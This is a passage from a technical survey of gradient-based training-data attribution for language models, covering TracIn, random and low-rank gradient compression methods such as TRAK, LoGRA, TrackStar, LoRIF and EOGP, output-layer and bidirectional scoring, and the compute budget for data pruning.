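Pruthi and colleagues also shorten gradients by random projection, multiplying each one by a random matrix G with d rows, whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/d. On average GᵀG is the identity matrix, so the dot product of two shortened gradients is on average the dot product of the originals. A larger d reduces the noise. For a linear layer, they project the gradient's two factors separately with much smaller matrices, which avoids building the full gradient.

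The TracIn paper uses shortened gradients on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. The classifier's last layer has about two million weights, and each gradient for that layer is shortened to 1,472 numbers. At four bytes per number, storing the gradients takes 7.5 gigabytes per checkpoint instead of about 10 terabytes.

### What the original experiments tested

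Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by searching for wrong labels. They gave 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability, which lowered a classifier's test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then ranked the images by self-influence, the score of an example with itself as the query. The top fifth of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, using only the last layer and every thirtieth checkpoint. The top fifth contained less than 50% when the images were ranked by influence functions or by representer points, another attribution method.

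Different checkpoints helped find different labelling errors. The 30th checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the 150th ranked more mislabelled trucks there, presumably because the network learned these classes at different times. Weighting all the checkpoints equally, instead of by learning rate, gave similar results. On the digit classifier, summing over every training step found the wrong labels only slightly faster than summing over checkpoints.

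When an example is its own query, the dot product is the squared length of its gradient. The experiment therefore shows that mislabelled examples have long gradients during training, but it gives little evidence about whether TracIn picks the right training examples for other queries.

Pruthi and colleagues also give examples of such pairs but don't check them by retraining. They trained a small text classifier to sort 560,000 Wikipedia abstracts into 14 classes, then looked for the training texts that most raised the loss on the article about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain. After they excluded misclassified texts, the top three were about a Renaissance poet who was also a politician, a pop singer who was also a politician, and a musician whose father was a politician. All three texts were labeled "artist", which would plausibly make it harder for the model to classify Azaña as an office-holder.

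### The price of several checkpoints

TracIn needs no curvature matrix or solver, but it doesn't reduce the work of obtaining gradients. Using K checkpoints requires K passes over the training data, and reusing the gradients later requires storing K sets of them. For the Tülu mixture and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, five checkpoints would take more than five days on one GPU and about 545 gigabytes of storage for the compressed gradients, plus space for the checkpoints.

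At this point TracIn no longer clearly needs less compute than influence functions. EK-FAC has to estimate the curvature first, but it then needs the training gradients at only one checkpoint. Each additional checkpoint offsets part of the compute TracIn saves by not estimating curvature, though TracIn still avoids storing any curvature matrices.

Many researchers use only the last checkpoint because of this overhead, as Isonuma and Titov (2024) note in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*. With one checkpoint, the learning rate is the same for every example and doesn't affect the ranking, so TracIn reduces to GradDot. GradDot requires one pass and works on any model with public weights. But it uses gradients only from the end of training, so in the example with pages A and B it would pick the wrong page.

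### Long gradients dominate

A dot product grows with the length of both vectors. If the query gradient is (1, 1), a training example with the same gradient scores 2, while an outlier with gradient (100, −90) scores 10, even though it is almost perpendicular to the query gradient. Such outliers, which can be garbled or misclassified texts, can rank near the top for many unrelated queries, which is why Pruthi and colleagues left misclassified texts out of the Azaña list.

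GradCos normalises the gradients to equal length, so their dot product becomes their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity did better than the dot product throughout Jiao and colleagues' benchmark. With GradCos, the two examples score 1 and 0.05.

Isonuma and Titov compared the methods with retraining on T5-XL, a model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of four small datasets, then retrained it without each one in turn and measured the effect on a test task. One dataset had a similar task to the test and the same answer format, one had a similar task in a different format, and two had unrelated tasks. In both versions of the experiment, retraining showed that the dataset with the similar task and same format mattered most. GradCos ranked all four datasets in the same order as retraining both times. GradDot and TracIn both ranked the dataset with a similar task but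 different format first, even though TracIn used a checkpoint every 128 steps of a 512-step run. Normalisation apparently helped more here than extra checkpoints, though with only four datasets to rank at a time, a correct order could partly be luck.

Normalising has a drawback in principle, because it discards the gradient's length. Under plain gradient descent, an example with a gradient ten times as long moves the model ten times as far. GradCos ignores this difference, so its scores no longer estimate each example's effect on the loss or add up to the total fall in loss.

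### How later steps change earlier ones

TracIn measures the effect of a step right after it happens, but the later steps also react to it. In the one-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1, every further step shrinks an earlier displacement by 10%. After 50 steps only 0.5% of it is left, yet TracIn still gives the early example full credit. To first order, the effect on the finished model of leaving z out of step t is

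$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}\big(I - \eta_k H_k\big)\right] \nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where H_k is the Hessian of the average loss on batch k. The product in the brackets passes the displacement through all the later steps.

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) approximate this expression without computing the Hessians. They replace each one with a matrix built from the gradients of the examples in its batch. They then work backwards from the last step, correcting each example's gradient for the effect of later, similar examples. If a text about quantum computing comes early and many others on the topic follow, its corrected gradient shrinks, because the model would have learned the same things from the others. They call the corrected gradient a data value embedding. The score is the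 dot product of this embedding and the query's gradient at the end of training, so the query can be chosen after training.

The method needs a shortened gradient of every example, saved during training. For Pythia-410M and 1% of the Pile, a large text corpus, the embeddings took 171 gigabytes, about as much as the store built by LoGRA, an influence-function method. Computing them from the saved gradients was 16 times as fast as building LoGRA's store (668 examples per second against 42), because LoGRA had to recompute all the gradients on the final model. Wang, Song and colleagues could check the scores against retraining only on a small digit classifier, where the scores agreed well with the effects of removing single examples. Differentiating through the run exactly also accounts for later steps, but it needs far more computing resources.

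### Most models train with Adam

TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, where each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, but language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and moves the parameter by about −ηm/√v. Parameters whose gradients are usually small therefore take larger steps relative to their gradients.

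Dividing each parameter's gradient by its typical size can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose gradients are typically around 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Training examples with gradients (10, 0) and (0, 0.2) have dot products of 10 and 0.2 with the query gradient, so the first ranks higher. After the division, the training gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the dot products are 1 and 2, so the second ranks higher.

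A simple correction replaces each training gradient with the step Adam would take from that gradient, given its running averages, m and v, at that checkpoint. Liu and colleagues include this correction in their library, and LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, relies on it. Each checkpoint must then contain m and v as well as the weights, which triples the number of values to save. Anyone who has only a model's published weights can't make the correction.

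It is also not exact, because v depends on the square of the whole batch's gradient, so the examples' contributions can no longer be calculated separately and added, and because both averages carry an example's effect into later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derive AdamW-influence, which follows a small change in one example's gradient through the parameters and both averages to the end of training. They compared it with SGD-influence, which also follows the change through later steps but assumes plain gradient descent. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one step and replaying the rest of the run.

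| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

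The correction roughly doubles the correlation on both language models. The table doesn't show how much TracIn would gain, because the baseline, unlike TracIn, accounts for later steps. Even with the right optimiser, AdamW-influence predicted the effects poorly at the highest learning rate for Llama. Both methods are linear approximations, and they get worse as the learning rate rises or as more steps follow the one in question.

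On a short GPT-2 run with 512 sequences, Liu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.845 for AdamW-influence when it used full gradients, slightly above the 0.833 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run. Methods like AdamW-influence need gradients and optimiser averages from every step, so they lose much of what TracInCP saves by using only a few checkpoints.

### Getting the dot products during training

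Training already runs a forward and backward pass over every example, and *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) computes the scores during those passes. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each step as a cooperative game among the examples in the batch. The payoff of a subset is the fall in the query's loss if the step had used only that subset. To first order, the payoff is a sum of dot products, one per example, so each example's Shapley value is its own term and the subsets don't have to be evaluated. Summed over the run, these first-order values are the same as TracIn computed at every step, but they don't require checkpoints.

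The program computes the dot products with a method called the ghost dot-product. It adds the query to the training batch and runs one backward pass, which produces the gradients of the query and all the training examples in factorised form. It computes the dot products from these factors, layer by layer, then uses the same factors to build the ordinary parameter update, leaving out the query. For long texts, building a layer's full gradient matrices can take less computation than using the factors, and the program can discard the matrices immediately.

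Wang, Mittal and colleagues timed this while training GPT2-small on one A100 GPU. They describe the running time as "very close to that of regular training" but give no exact figure. Computing separate gradients in the obvious way was more than 30 times slower. With their batch size of 16 sequences, one query of the same length adds about 6% to the forward and backward passes, plus the dot products. A GPU with too little memory for the whole batch must process it in parts, which takes longer.

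A second-order version also accounts for interactions between examples in a batch, so near-copies share credit instead of each getting the full amount. It needs another backward pass and makes training about twice as slow. The gain in accuracy is modest. In tests on random subsets of a batch, the first-order formula was generally within 10% of the true change in loss and the second-order one within 4%. Neither accounts for how one step affects later ones.

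In one experiment, Wang, Mittal and colleagues scored about ten billion tokens of the Pile by their effect on held-out text. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores. A new model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, but computing the scores had first required a full training run.

Another experiment tried to trace new texts back to the training passages they were based on. GPT-4 wrote the texts on topics loosely related to the passages, such as a story about a violinist who discovers jazz, based on a passage about a Malaysian band. Among some 320,000 training passages, the first-order scores ranked the original 146th on average, compared with 292nd for influence functions and about 20,900th for a word-matching search. However, the influence functions used only the last layer, and nobody retrained the model to confirm that the passages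 had contributed.

These runs used AdamW, while the scores assumed plain gradient descent. Wang, Mittal and colleagues left an extension to Adam for future work.

The more basic limitation is that the queries must exist before training begins. A developer who wants to know which data help on a fixed benchmark has them by then. But an engineer who discovers after release that the model says "Paris" can't compute the scores this way, because the program has discarded the gradients. For such cases, Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from them. This is TracInCP again, and it requires a pass over the training data for each checkpoint.

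## How can a whole training set be searched without keeping full gradients?

Storing gradients lets researchers answer new queries without another pass over the training data, but full gradients are far too big to keep, so they store a short summary of each one. The summary must be small, quick to compute, and usable for queries not known in advance. Since 2023, a series of methods has made these summaries smaller and faster to compute, each easing a bottleneck in earlier ones. All of them still require running the model over all the training data at least once.

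### Random projection in TRAK

TRAK, by Park and colleagues, starts from logistic regression, for which a well-known formula estimates how a prediction changes after the removal of one training example. To use this formula on a neural network, TRAK treats the network as linear near its final parameters. The entries of an example's gradient then play the role of its input features. (TRAK takes the gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer, not of the loss.)

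A network with billions of parameters would have billions of such features, and the formula needs the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per feature. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient g by a random matrix P with only k rows, which gives a short vector φ = Pg. The short vectors of all the training examples form the rows of a matrix Φ. In the simplified form that *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes, the score of training example z for query q is

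$$\tau(z,q) = \phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z),$$

where p_z is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for z. Examples that the model has already learned well therefore score lower. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian, and for k = 4,096 it needs only 67 megabytes.

Random projection preserves dot products only roughly. Two perpendicular gradients of length 1 have a dot product of zero, but after they are projected down to k numbers each, it is typically off by about 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,096. Among a million unrelated training examples, the largest dot product to arise by chance would be nearly five times that, about 0.075, so a relevant example with a true value of 0.05 could easily be lost among them. Halving the error takes four times as many numbers per example.

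Park and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging scores over several trained models. On two small benchmarks, TRAK predicted the results of retraining as well as datamodels, which fit their scores to the outputs of thousands of retrained models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. But the developer of a large language model usually has only one trained copy of it.

The bottleneck in TRAK is the projection. For 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, the projection matrix P would take up 1.2 terabytes, so TRAK generates its entries as needed. This saves memory, but the multiplication still takes 2k operations per parameter. For k = 4,096 that is 8,192 operations per parameter, compared with about 3,072 to compute the gradient of a 512-token text. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) report in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that TRAK ran out of memory on models with more than a billion parameters,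 even on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

### Two small projections per layer in LoGRA

Choe and colleagues replace the huge matrix with two small ones per layer, P_i and P_o, which shorten the gradient's two factors separately. Pruthi and colleagues had already done this in TracIn, but Choe and colleagues combined it with a curvature matrix and applied it to much larger models. In their method, LoGRA, the projected gradient for a layer with inputs a_t and output derivatives g_t is

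$$P_o\Big(\sum_t g_t a_t^\top\Big)P_i^\top = \sum_t (P_o g_t)(P_i a_t)^\top.$$

For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, shortening both vectors to 64 numbers each and combining them into a 64-by-64 grid takes about 530,000 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for building the full gradient. For a model with eight billion parameters and a k of about 4,000, Choe and colleagues estimate that LoGRA's projection matrices need one gigabyte of memory, while a single dense matrix would need 128 terabytes.

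LoGRA is also easy to add to existing training code. It gives each linear layer a small side branch made of P_i, a middle matrix of zeros and the transpose of P_o. Because of the zeros, the branch doesn't change the model's output. The gradient with respect to the middle matrix is exactly the projected gradient, so standard software can compute it.

On Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, Choe and colleagues report that LoGRA achieved up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC influence with a fifth of the GPU memory. The throughput figure covers only the scoring step, in which LoGRA compared 79,004 pairs of training and query texts per second on one A100 GPU and EK-FAC compared 12.2. EK-FAC recomputed the training gradients for every four queries, while LoGRA read its gradients from disk and scored 256 queries at once. With four queries at a time, LoGRA compared about 1,600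 pairs per second, or 131 times as many as EK-FAC.

LoGRA must also build its store, which takes about 59 hours at the measured 4,696 tokens per second. Scoring 256 queries then takes less than two hours. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours for the same queries, so LoGRA is about 185 times as fast for the first batch, counting the time to build the store. The speedup approaches 6,500 times only after many batches. It would presumably be smaller against a version of EK-FAC that compresses the query gradients, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* did to share one pass among hundreds of queries.

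The store takes 3.5 terabytes, although the text is only a few gigabytes. Choe and colleagues say that storage, more than computation, kept them from using a larger dataset. They quote prices of about $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage and $4 an hour for an A100. At those prices, keeping the store for three months costs about as much as building it.

LoGRA's projection can be noisier than TRAK's, because its two small matrices contain far fewer random numbers. Suppose two one-token texts have the same input to a layer but perpendicular derivatives at its output, so the true dot product of their gradients is zero. If LoGRA projects the input and the output derivative to 64 numbers each, its typical error is about 1/8 of the product of the gradients' lengths, while a dense random matrix with 4,096 rows has a typical error of 1/64. This extra error is probably smaller for longer texts,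 since their gradients add up many different inputs.

Choe and colleagues also tried replacing the random matrices with the leading eigenvectors of the two K-FAC matrices. The eigenvectors gave more accurate scores on small image models, but the random matrices did better on GPT-2, so the team used random matrices for the large models.

### A whole pretraining corpus in TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, were the first to search the complete pretraining corpus of a model with billions of parameters. Earlier studies of such models had searched only a sample. Their method, TrackStar, reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. They used it on a model with eight billion parameters, whose corpus, the English part of the web collection C4, contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The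 reduced gradients take up 87 terabytes.

TrackStar uses the same two-sided projection as LoGRA but adds several corrections:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

V is the optimiser's running average of squared gradients, and dividing by its square root rescales each parameter, as in the Adam correction to TracIn. The rescaling has to happen before the projection, because afterwards each number mixes contributions from many parameters. R is the curvature matrix of the projected gradients. To keep it small, Chang and colleagues ignore interactions between 16 blocks of the model, which leaves 16 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Dividing by the gradients' lengths at the end removes the advantage of long passages, which tend to have long gradients.

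The matrix R also removes a problem with queries that share a template. If every query has the form "X is located in the following country:", part of each query's gradient comes only from the template, and passages that resemble the template can outrank those about X. Chang and colleagues therefore estimate R partly from the queries' own gradients, which shrinks gradients along the roughly 1,000 directions that the queries have most in common. They apply R after the projection, so they can adapt it to a new kind of query without recomputing any training gradients.

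Computing the gradients still takes about half as much compute as pretraining did, because the model trained on the corpus for two epochs. Searching takes much less compute. Reading the store at ten gigabytes per second takes about 2.4 hours, and a single read can serve thousands of queries. But storage grows with the corpus, and a store of this kind would need more than five petabytes for ten trillion tokens.

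Result quality began to level off at around 65,536 numbers per passage for the models with 154 million and one billion parameters. It was still rising at that length for the eight-billion-parameter model, and Chang and colleagues stopped there only because of the store's size. Larger models may therefore need longer summaries as well as more computation per token. Chang and colleagues suggest that tracing facts is especially demanding because it requires telling many people and places apart, and that other tasks may need fewer numbers.

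### Sparse projection in GraSS

Applying even two small dense matrices takes time, which grows with the length of the summary. GraSS, a 2025 method, reduces this work by ignoring most of the gradient. Heo and colleagues describe it as combining gradient sparsification, which keeps only some of the entries, with a sparse random projection.

Their implementation keeps a random selection of entries from each of the gradient's factors and then applies CountSketch, a projection that assigns each entry to one of k buckets and gives it a random sign. The summary is the list of bucket totals. For example, if the vector is (3, 0, −1, 2) and there are two buckets, the first and third entries might go into the first bucket with signs + and −, and the other two into the second, both with sign +. The summary is then (3 + 1, 0 + 2) = (4, 2). Dot products stay the same on average over the random choices.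 Each entry takes one addition, whereas a dense matrix takes k multiplications per entry, so a longer summary hardly takes longer to compute.

GraSS loses the entries it doesn't select, and entries that share a bucket interfere with each other. It also saves no storage compared with other methods that reduce a gradient to k numbers.

### Low-rank factors in LoRIF

Once the gradient summaries are stored, reading them takes most of the search time. In their LoRIF paper, Li and colleagues timed LoGRA on GPT2-small with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries. The search took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. The curvature matrix also limits how long the summaries can be, because it has D² entries for a layer with D numbers per example. LoRIF reduces both the loading time and the storage needed for the curvature matrix.

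After a two-sided projection, a layer's gradient is still a d₂-by-d₁ matrix. LoRIF approximates it as uvᵀ, where u and v have c columns each, and stores only u and v. This takes c(d₁ + d₂) numbers instead of d₁d₂. For a 192-by-768 matrix and c = 1, that is 960 numbers instead of 147,456.

For the curvature, LoRIF computes a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) of the matrix that contains all the projected training gradients. This yields the r steepest directions, which form the columns of a matrix V, and their curvatures s₁ to s_r. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, then gives

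$$\big(V S V^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[I - V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}\right)V^\top\right],$$

where S is the diagonal matrix of the s_j. The program never needs a D-by-D matrix. For D = 147,456 and r = 4,096, V takes 2.4 gigabytes, while the full matrix takes 87.

The formula keeps the flat directions but treats their curvature as zero. In the two-parameter case with training gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), query gradient (1, 1) and damping of 1, keeping only the steeper direction's curvature gives scores of 0.545 and 1. The exact scores are 0.545 and 0.667, so the second score is too high but the ranking is right.

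Rank-1 factors cut the search on GPT2-small from 211 seconds to 11, and the truncated SVD cut it further to 7. At the same projection size, rank-1 factors alone also reduced accuracy, as measured by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), from 0.31 to 0.19. Li and colleagues recover the loss by using the saved space for larger projections. The table shows some of their results for 487 queries. "Shortened 64-fold" means that the projected gradient has 64 times fewer entries than the original, before any low-rank factorization.

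| Method | LDS | Store | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 0.394 | 2 GiB (curvature only) | 20 hours |
| LoGRA, shortened 64-fold | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, shortened 16-fold, rank 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGRA, shortened 256-fold | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, shortened 16-fold, rank 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |

At moderate accuracy, LoRIF needs about a ninth of LoGRA's storage and half its time. At the highest accuracy, it saves little storage and takes longer than LoGRA. Almost all of the loss in accuracy comes from the low-rank factors. With the truncated SVD but complete projected gradients, the LDS was 0.388, close to that of EK-FAC, but storage grew to 2.2 tebibytes. A rank-1 factor captures only 30 to 39% of the squared length of the projected gradients on GPT2-small and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, compared with 55 to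 74% on the open model Apertus-70B. Li and colleagues don't attribute this difference to size alone, since the models also differ in architecture and data.

Li and colleagues used LoRIF to index 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B. On two Nvidia H200 GPUs, preparation took 186 hours for a 334 GiB store and 200 hours for a 1,335 GiB store. Computing and saving the gradients took 195 of those 200 hours. Running 1,000 queries then took 223 seconds with the smaller store and 844 seconds with the larger one, compared with 1,088 seconds for LoGRA with a 1,815 GiB store. To limit the time for the gradient pass, they cut each example off after 512 tokens, so nothing later in a conversation could affect its score.

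LoGRA's preparation took 180 hours, slightly less than LoRIF's. Including preparation, LoRIF takes less total time than LoGRA after 25 batches of 1,000 queries with the smaller store, and after 295 batches with the larger one.

### The best linear summary in EOGP

Random projection treats all directions alike, although some matter much more to influence scores than others. Heo and colleagues worked out which k numbers per example would keep the scores as accurate as possible for unknown future queries. They begin by writing the influence score as a plain dot product. If H_λ is the damped curvature matrix, then

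$$q^\top H_\lambda^{-1} g = \big(H_\lambda^{-1/2}q\big)\cdot\big(H_\lambda^{-1/2}g\big) = \tilde q\cdot\tilde t.$$

They call multiplication by H_λ^(−1/2) half-whitening. It divides each component of a gradient by the square root of the damped curvature. The query's gradient is divided in the same way, so each term in the dot product of the two gradients is divided by the full damped curvature.

A linear summary of k numbers amounts to replacing t̃ with Rt̃, where R is a matrix of rank at most k. The error in the score is then q̃ · (t̃ − Rt̃). For queries with q̃ of length 1, this error is largest when q̃ points in the same direction as t̃ − Rt̃, and it then equals the length of t̃ − Rt̃. The best summary is therefore the one that minimizes the average squared length of t̃ − Rt̃ over the training examples.

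Principal component analysis (PCA) solves this problem. It finds the k perpendicular directions in which the half-whitened gradients have the largest mean square, and keeps only the components along them. The error is the sum of the mean squares in the other directions, and no other linear summary of k numbers has a smaller error by this measure.

The measure is an average over training examples for the worst possible query, so the summary can be poor for a particular query. In the two-parameter case, the half-whitened training gradients are (1.28, 0) and (0, 0.82), with mean squares of 0.82 and 0.33. If there is room for only one number, PCA keeps the first component because its mean square is larger. For the query (1, 1), the two examples then score 0.545 and 0, although the second should rank higher, with a score of 0.667.

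PCA on the full gradients of a large model is impossible, so the method, EOGP, approximates it in two steps. In each linear layer, it first keeps the components along the 262,144 EK-FAC directions with the highest curvature. If the gradients' mean square in a direction equals its curvature c, half-whitening changes that mean square to c/(c + λ), which is smallest in the flattest directions. EOGP drops these directions, although Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that they carry some useful information. EOGP then reduces the remaining components to 2,048 with PCA, which Heo and colleagues fitted to 10,000 training conversations. This step corrects for the small difference between EK-FAC's directions and the principal ones.

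Finally, EOGP stores only the sign of each component, which takes one bit, and one scale per layer, the average absolute value. For example, it stores (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.7) as the signs + − + − and the scale 0.4. The query keeps its full precision, so for a query with components (2, −1, 1, −1), the estimated dot product is 0.4 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.0, and the true value is 2.1.

Storing each component as a single bit works well for EOGP but not for every kind of summary. On GPT-2 with 96 kilobytes per example, the median correlation between scores from one-bit and 16-bit storage was 0.92 for EOGP but 0.09 for LoGRA with random matrices. At equal storage, one-bit EOGP also reproduced EK-FAC's top-ranked examples better than the 16-bit version, because it could keep 16 times as many components.

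The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 448 of these linear layers. Each layer's summary is 2,048 bits plus a two-byte scale, or 258 bytes, so one example needs 115.6 kilobytes of storage instead of the 62.4 gigabytes for a full gradient, about 540,000 times less. Each example's summary takes 0.247 seconds to compute on one B200 GPU, so a million take about 69 hours.

Fitting the PCA takes another 18 minutes, and Heo and colleagues don't include the time needed to estimate the EK-FAC curvature. LoGRA took 0.278 seconds per example in the same test, so better compression barely shortened the gradient pass.

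A million summaries take up 116 gigabytes. The PCA matrices, which all the examples share, take up 481 gigabytes, more than the summaries do until the store holds about four million examples. Keeping only 256 components per layer reduces the matrices to 60 gigabytes and each summary to 15 kilobytes. The matrices also slow down queries. Scoring 100 queries against only 1,000 stored examples took a minute, including the time to load the matrices and apply them to the queries.

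Heo and colleagues could not retrain OLMo 2 many times, so they compared EOGP's scores with those of uncompressed EK-FAC. This comparison measures the error that compression adds, but not any error in EK-FAC itself. They could check the scores against retraining only on GPT-2, where EOGP with 96 kilobytes per example had a higher LDS than LoGRA, GraSS and LoRIF with 1,536 kilobytes.

### Only the output layer in RISE

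All these methods need a backward pass for every training example. RISE, by Ran and colleagues, avoids it by using only the output layer, which turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. At token position t, the gradient of this layer is

$$\nabla_W L_t = r_t h_t^\top, \qquad r_t = p_t - y_t,$$

where h_t is the hidden state, p_t the vector of predicted probabilities and y_t a vector with a 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Warsaw" 0.3 and everything else 0.1, and the text continues with "Paris", then r_t is −0.4 for "Paris", 0.3 for "Warsaw" and 0.1 spread over the rest. The forward pass already computes both h_t and p_t. RISE therefore needs about two operations per parameter and token instead of six.

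The vector r_t has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, but most are close to zero. Ran and colleagues found that the entries for the 128 most probable tokens and the correct token account for 99.6% of its squared length. RISE discards the other entries and compresses r_t and h_t with CountSketch before multiplying them.

Two texts that express the same idea in different words can have very different vectors r_t. RISE therefore adds a second score that replaces r_t with Wᵀr_t, the difference between the average embedding of the predicted tokens and the embedding of the correct one. An embedding is a vector that represents a token, and similar words tend to have similar embeddings. In one small test with a query sentence about a cat sleeping on a blanket, the second score moved "Feline dozing on coverlet" from sixth place to fourth, ahead of two texts that only shared words with the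 query.

For OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, the smallest index that Ran and colleagues built took 6.2 megabytes for 5,000 examples, or about 1.2 kilobytes each. At that rate, an index of the 939,344 examples in the Tülu mixture would fit into 1.2 gigabytes. The 5,000-example index took 4.3 minutes to build, while TrackStar's took 11 minutes and filled 1.1 gigabytes.

RISE ignores most of the gradient. Ran and colleagues estimate that the output layer accounts for about 30% of the squared length of a large model's gradient. The rest comes from the internal layers, which affect a RISE score only through the hidden state and the predictions. RISE also makes no correction for curvature, and it scales the compressed vectors to length 1 at every token. A token the model predicted almost perfectly therefore counts as much as one it got badly wrong, although the second would change the parameters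 far more. Because of these changes and the added score, RISE is better understood as measuring similarity than as estimating the leave-one-out effect.

The small index also becomes less accurate as the collection grows. Ran and colleagues planted 438 texts containing the trigger word "howdy!" among other documents and searched for them. With about 105,000 documents, 24% of the top ten results contained the word, and with about a million, only 6% did. BM25, a standard word-matching search, did worse, with 7% and 3%.

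### Changing the model and watching the training data

Influence can also be measured in reverse. The influence score ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) stays the same if q and z trade places, because H is symmetric. Suppose that someone trains the finished model a little on the query, moving the parameters by −αH⁻¹∇L(q). To first order, the loss on a training example z then changes by

$$L(z,\theta') - L(z,\theta) \approx -\alpha\,\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(q).$$

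This is the influence score times −α. After changing the model once, we can therefore score every training example by measuring its loss before and after the change, using only forward passes. Ko and colleagues proposed this reversal in 2024 as the mirrored influence hypothesis. Actual networks are not linear, so it is only a hypothesis that the two directions agree for them.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two altered copies of the trained model, one by taking ten steps that lower the loss on the query and the other by taking ten steps that raise it. They divide each step by a diagonal estimate of the Fisher matrix to limit damage to the model's other abilities. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two altered models.

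Using both directions can cancel part of the error from curvature. In the one-parameter model with loss ½(θ − z)², let θ be 0 and the training example z be 4, so the loss is 8. Moving θ up by 0.4 lowers the loss by 1.52, and moving it down by 0.4 raises it by 1.68. Half the difference between the two altered losses is 1.6, which is exactly the first-order effect. In tests on a GPT-2-style model, using both directions worked better than using either alone.

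The method needs neither a gradient store nor separate gradients for the training texts at query time. It can score whole texts, passages or single tokens, because a text's loss is the average of its tokens' losses, and the same two passes show which tokens' losses changed most. But taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a page that supports the answer "Paris" and a page that contradicts it can get the same score. The diagonal Fisher matrix also approximates curvature much more crudely than EK-FAC does.

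The greatest drawback is that compute grows with the number of queries, because each query requires its own pair of altered models and so its own two forward passes. For P parameters and D tokens, those two passes take about 4PD operations, less than the 6PD needed to compute all the gradients once. But two queries take about 8PD, more than the single gradient pass needed to build a gradient store.

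Berdoz and colleagues tested the method only on GPT-2-style models they trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and two million tokens of literature. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring training texts for four generated passages and retrained the literary model. This raised the loss on the passages more than removing the texts ranked highest by TrackStar or two text-search methods. They consider two passes per query impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

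## Do gradient-based pruning scores pay for themselves in language-model training?

When training a single model, the gains from gradient-based pruning usually don't justify the compute spent on scoring, unless a much smaller model computes the scores. Pruning is meant to save compute or produce a better model with the same amount, so the compute used for scoring counts against it. Attribution is used to answer questions about a model, and the answers may justify a lot of compute.

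### The budget test

Selection is worthwhile if scoring the data and training on the chosen subset together cost less than training on everything to the same quality. It is also worthwhile if it gives a better model for the same total. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, express this as a limit on the sum of the two costs:

$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le C_{\max}.$$

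The sum covers the whole pool 𝒟, not just the chosen subset S, because a method has to score an example before rejecting it.

Training a model with P parameters on D tokens for E epochs takes about 6PDE operations. Suppose a method keeps a fraction f of the data and takes gradients from K checkpoints of a scoring model with P_s parameters. Selection then costs less than training on everything if

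$$6KP_sD + 6fPDE < 6PDE, \quad\text{or}\quad K\,\frac{P_s}{P} < (1-f)E.$$

Scores that need only a forward pass take a third as much compute as gradient-based scores. The table applies this to a model with eight billion parameters, one billion tokens, one epoch and one checkpoint, with 5% of the data kept.

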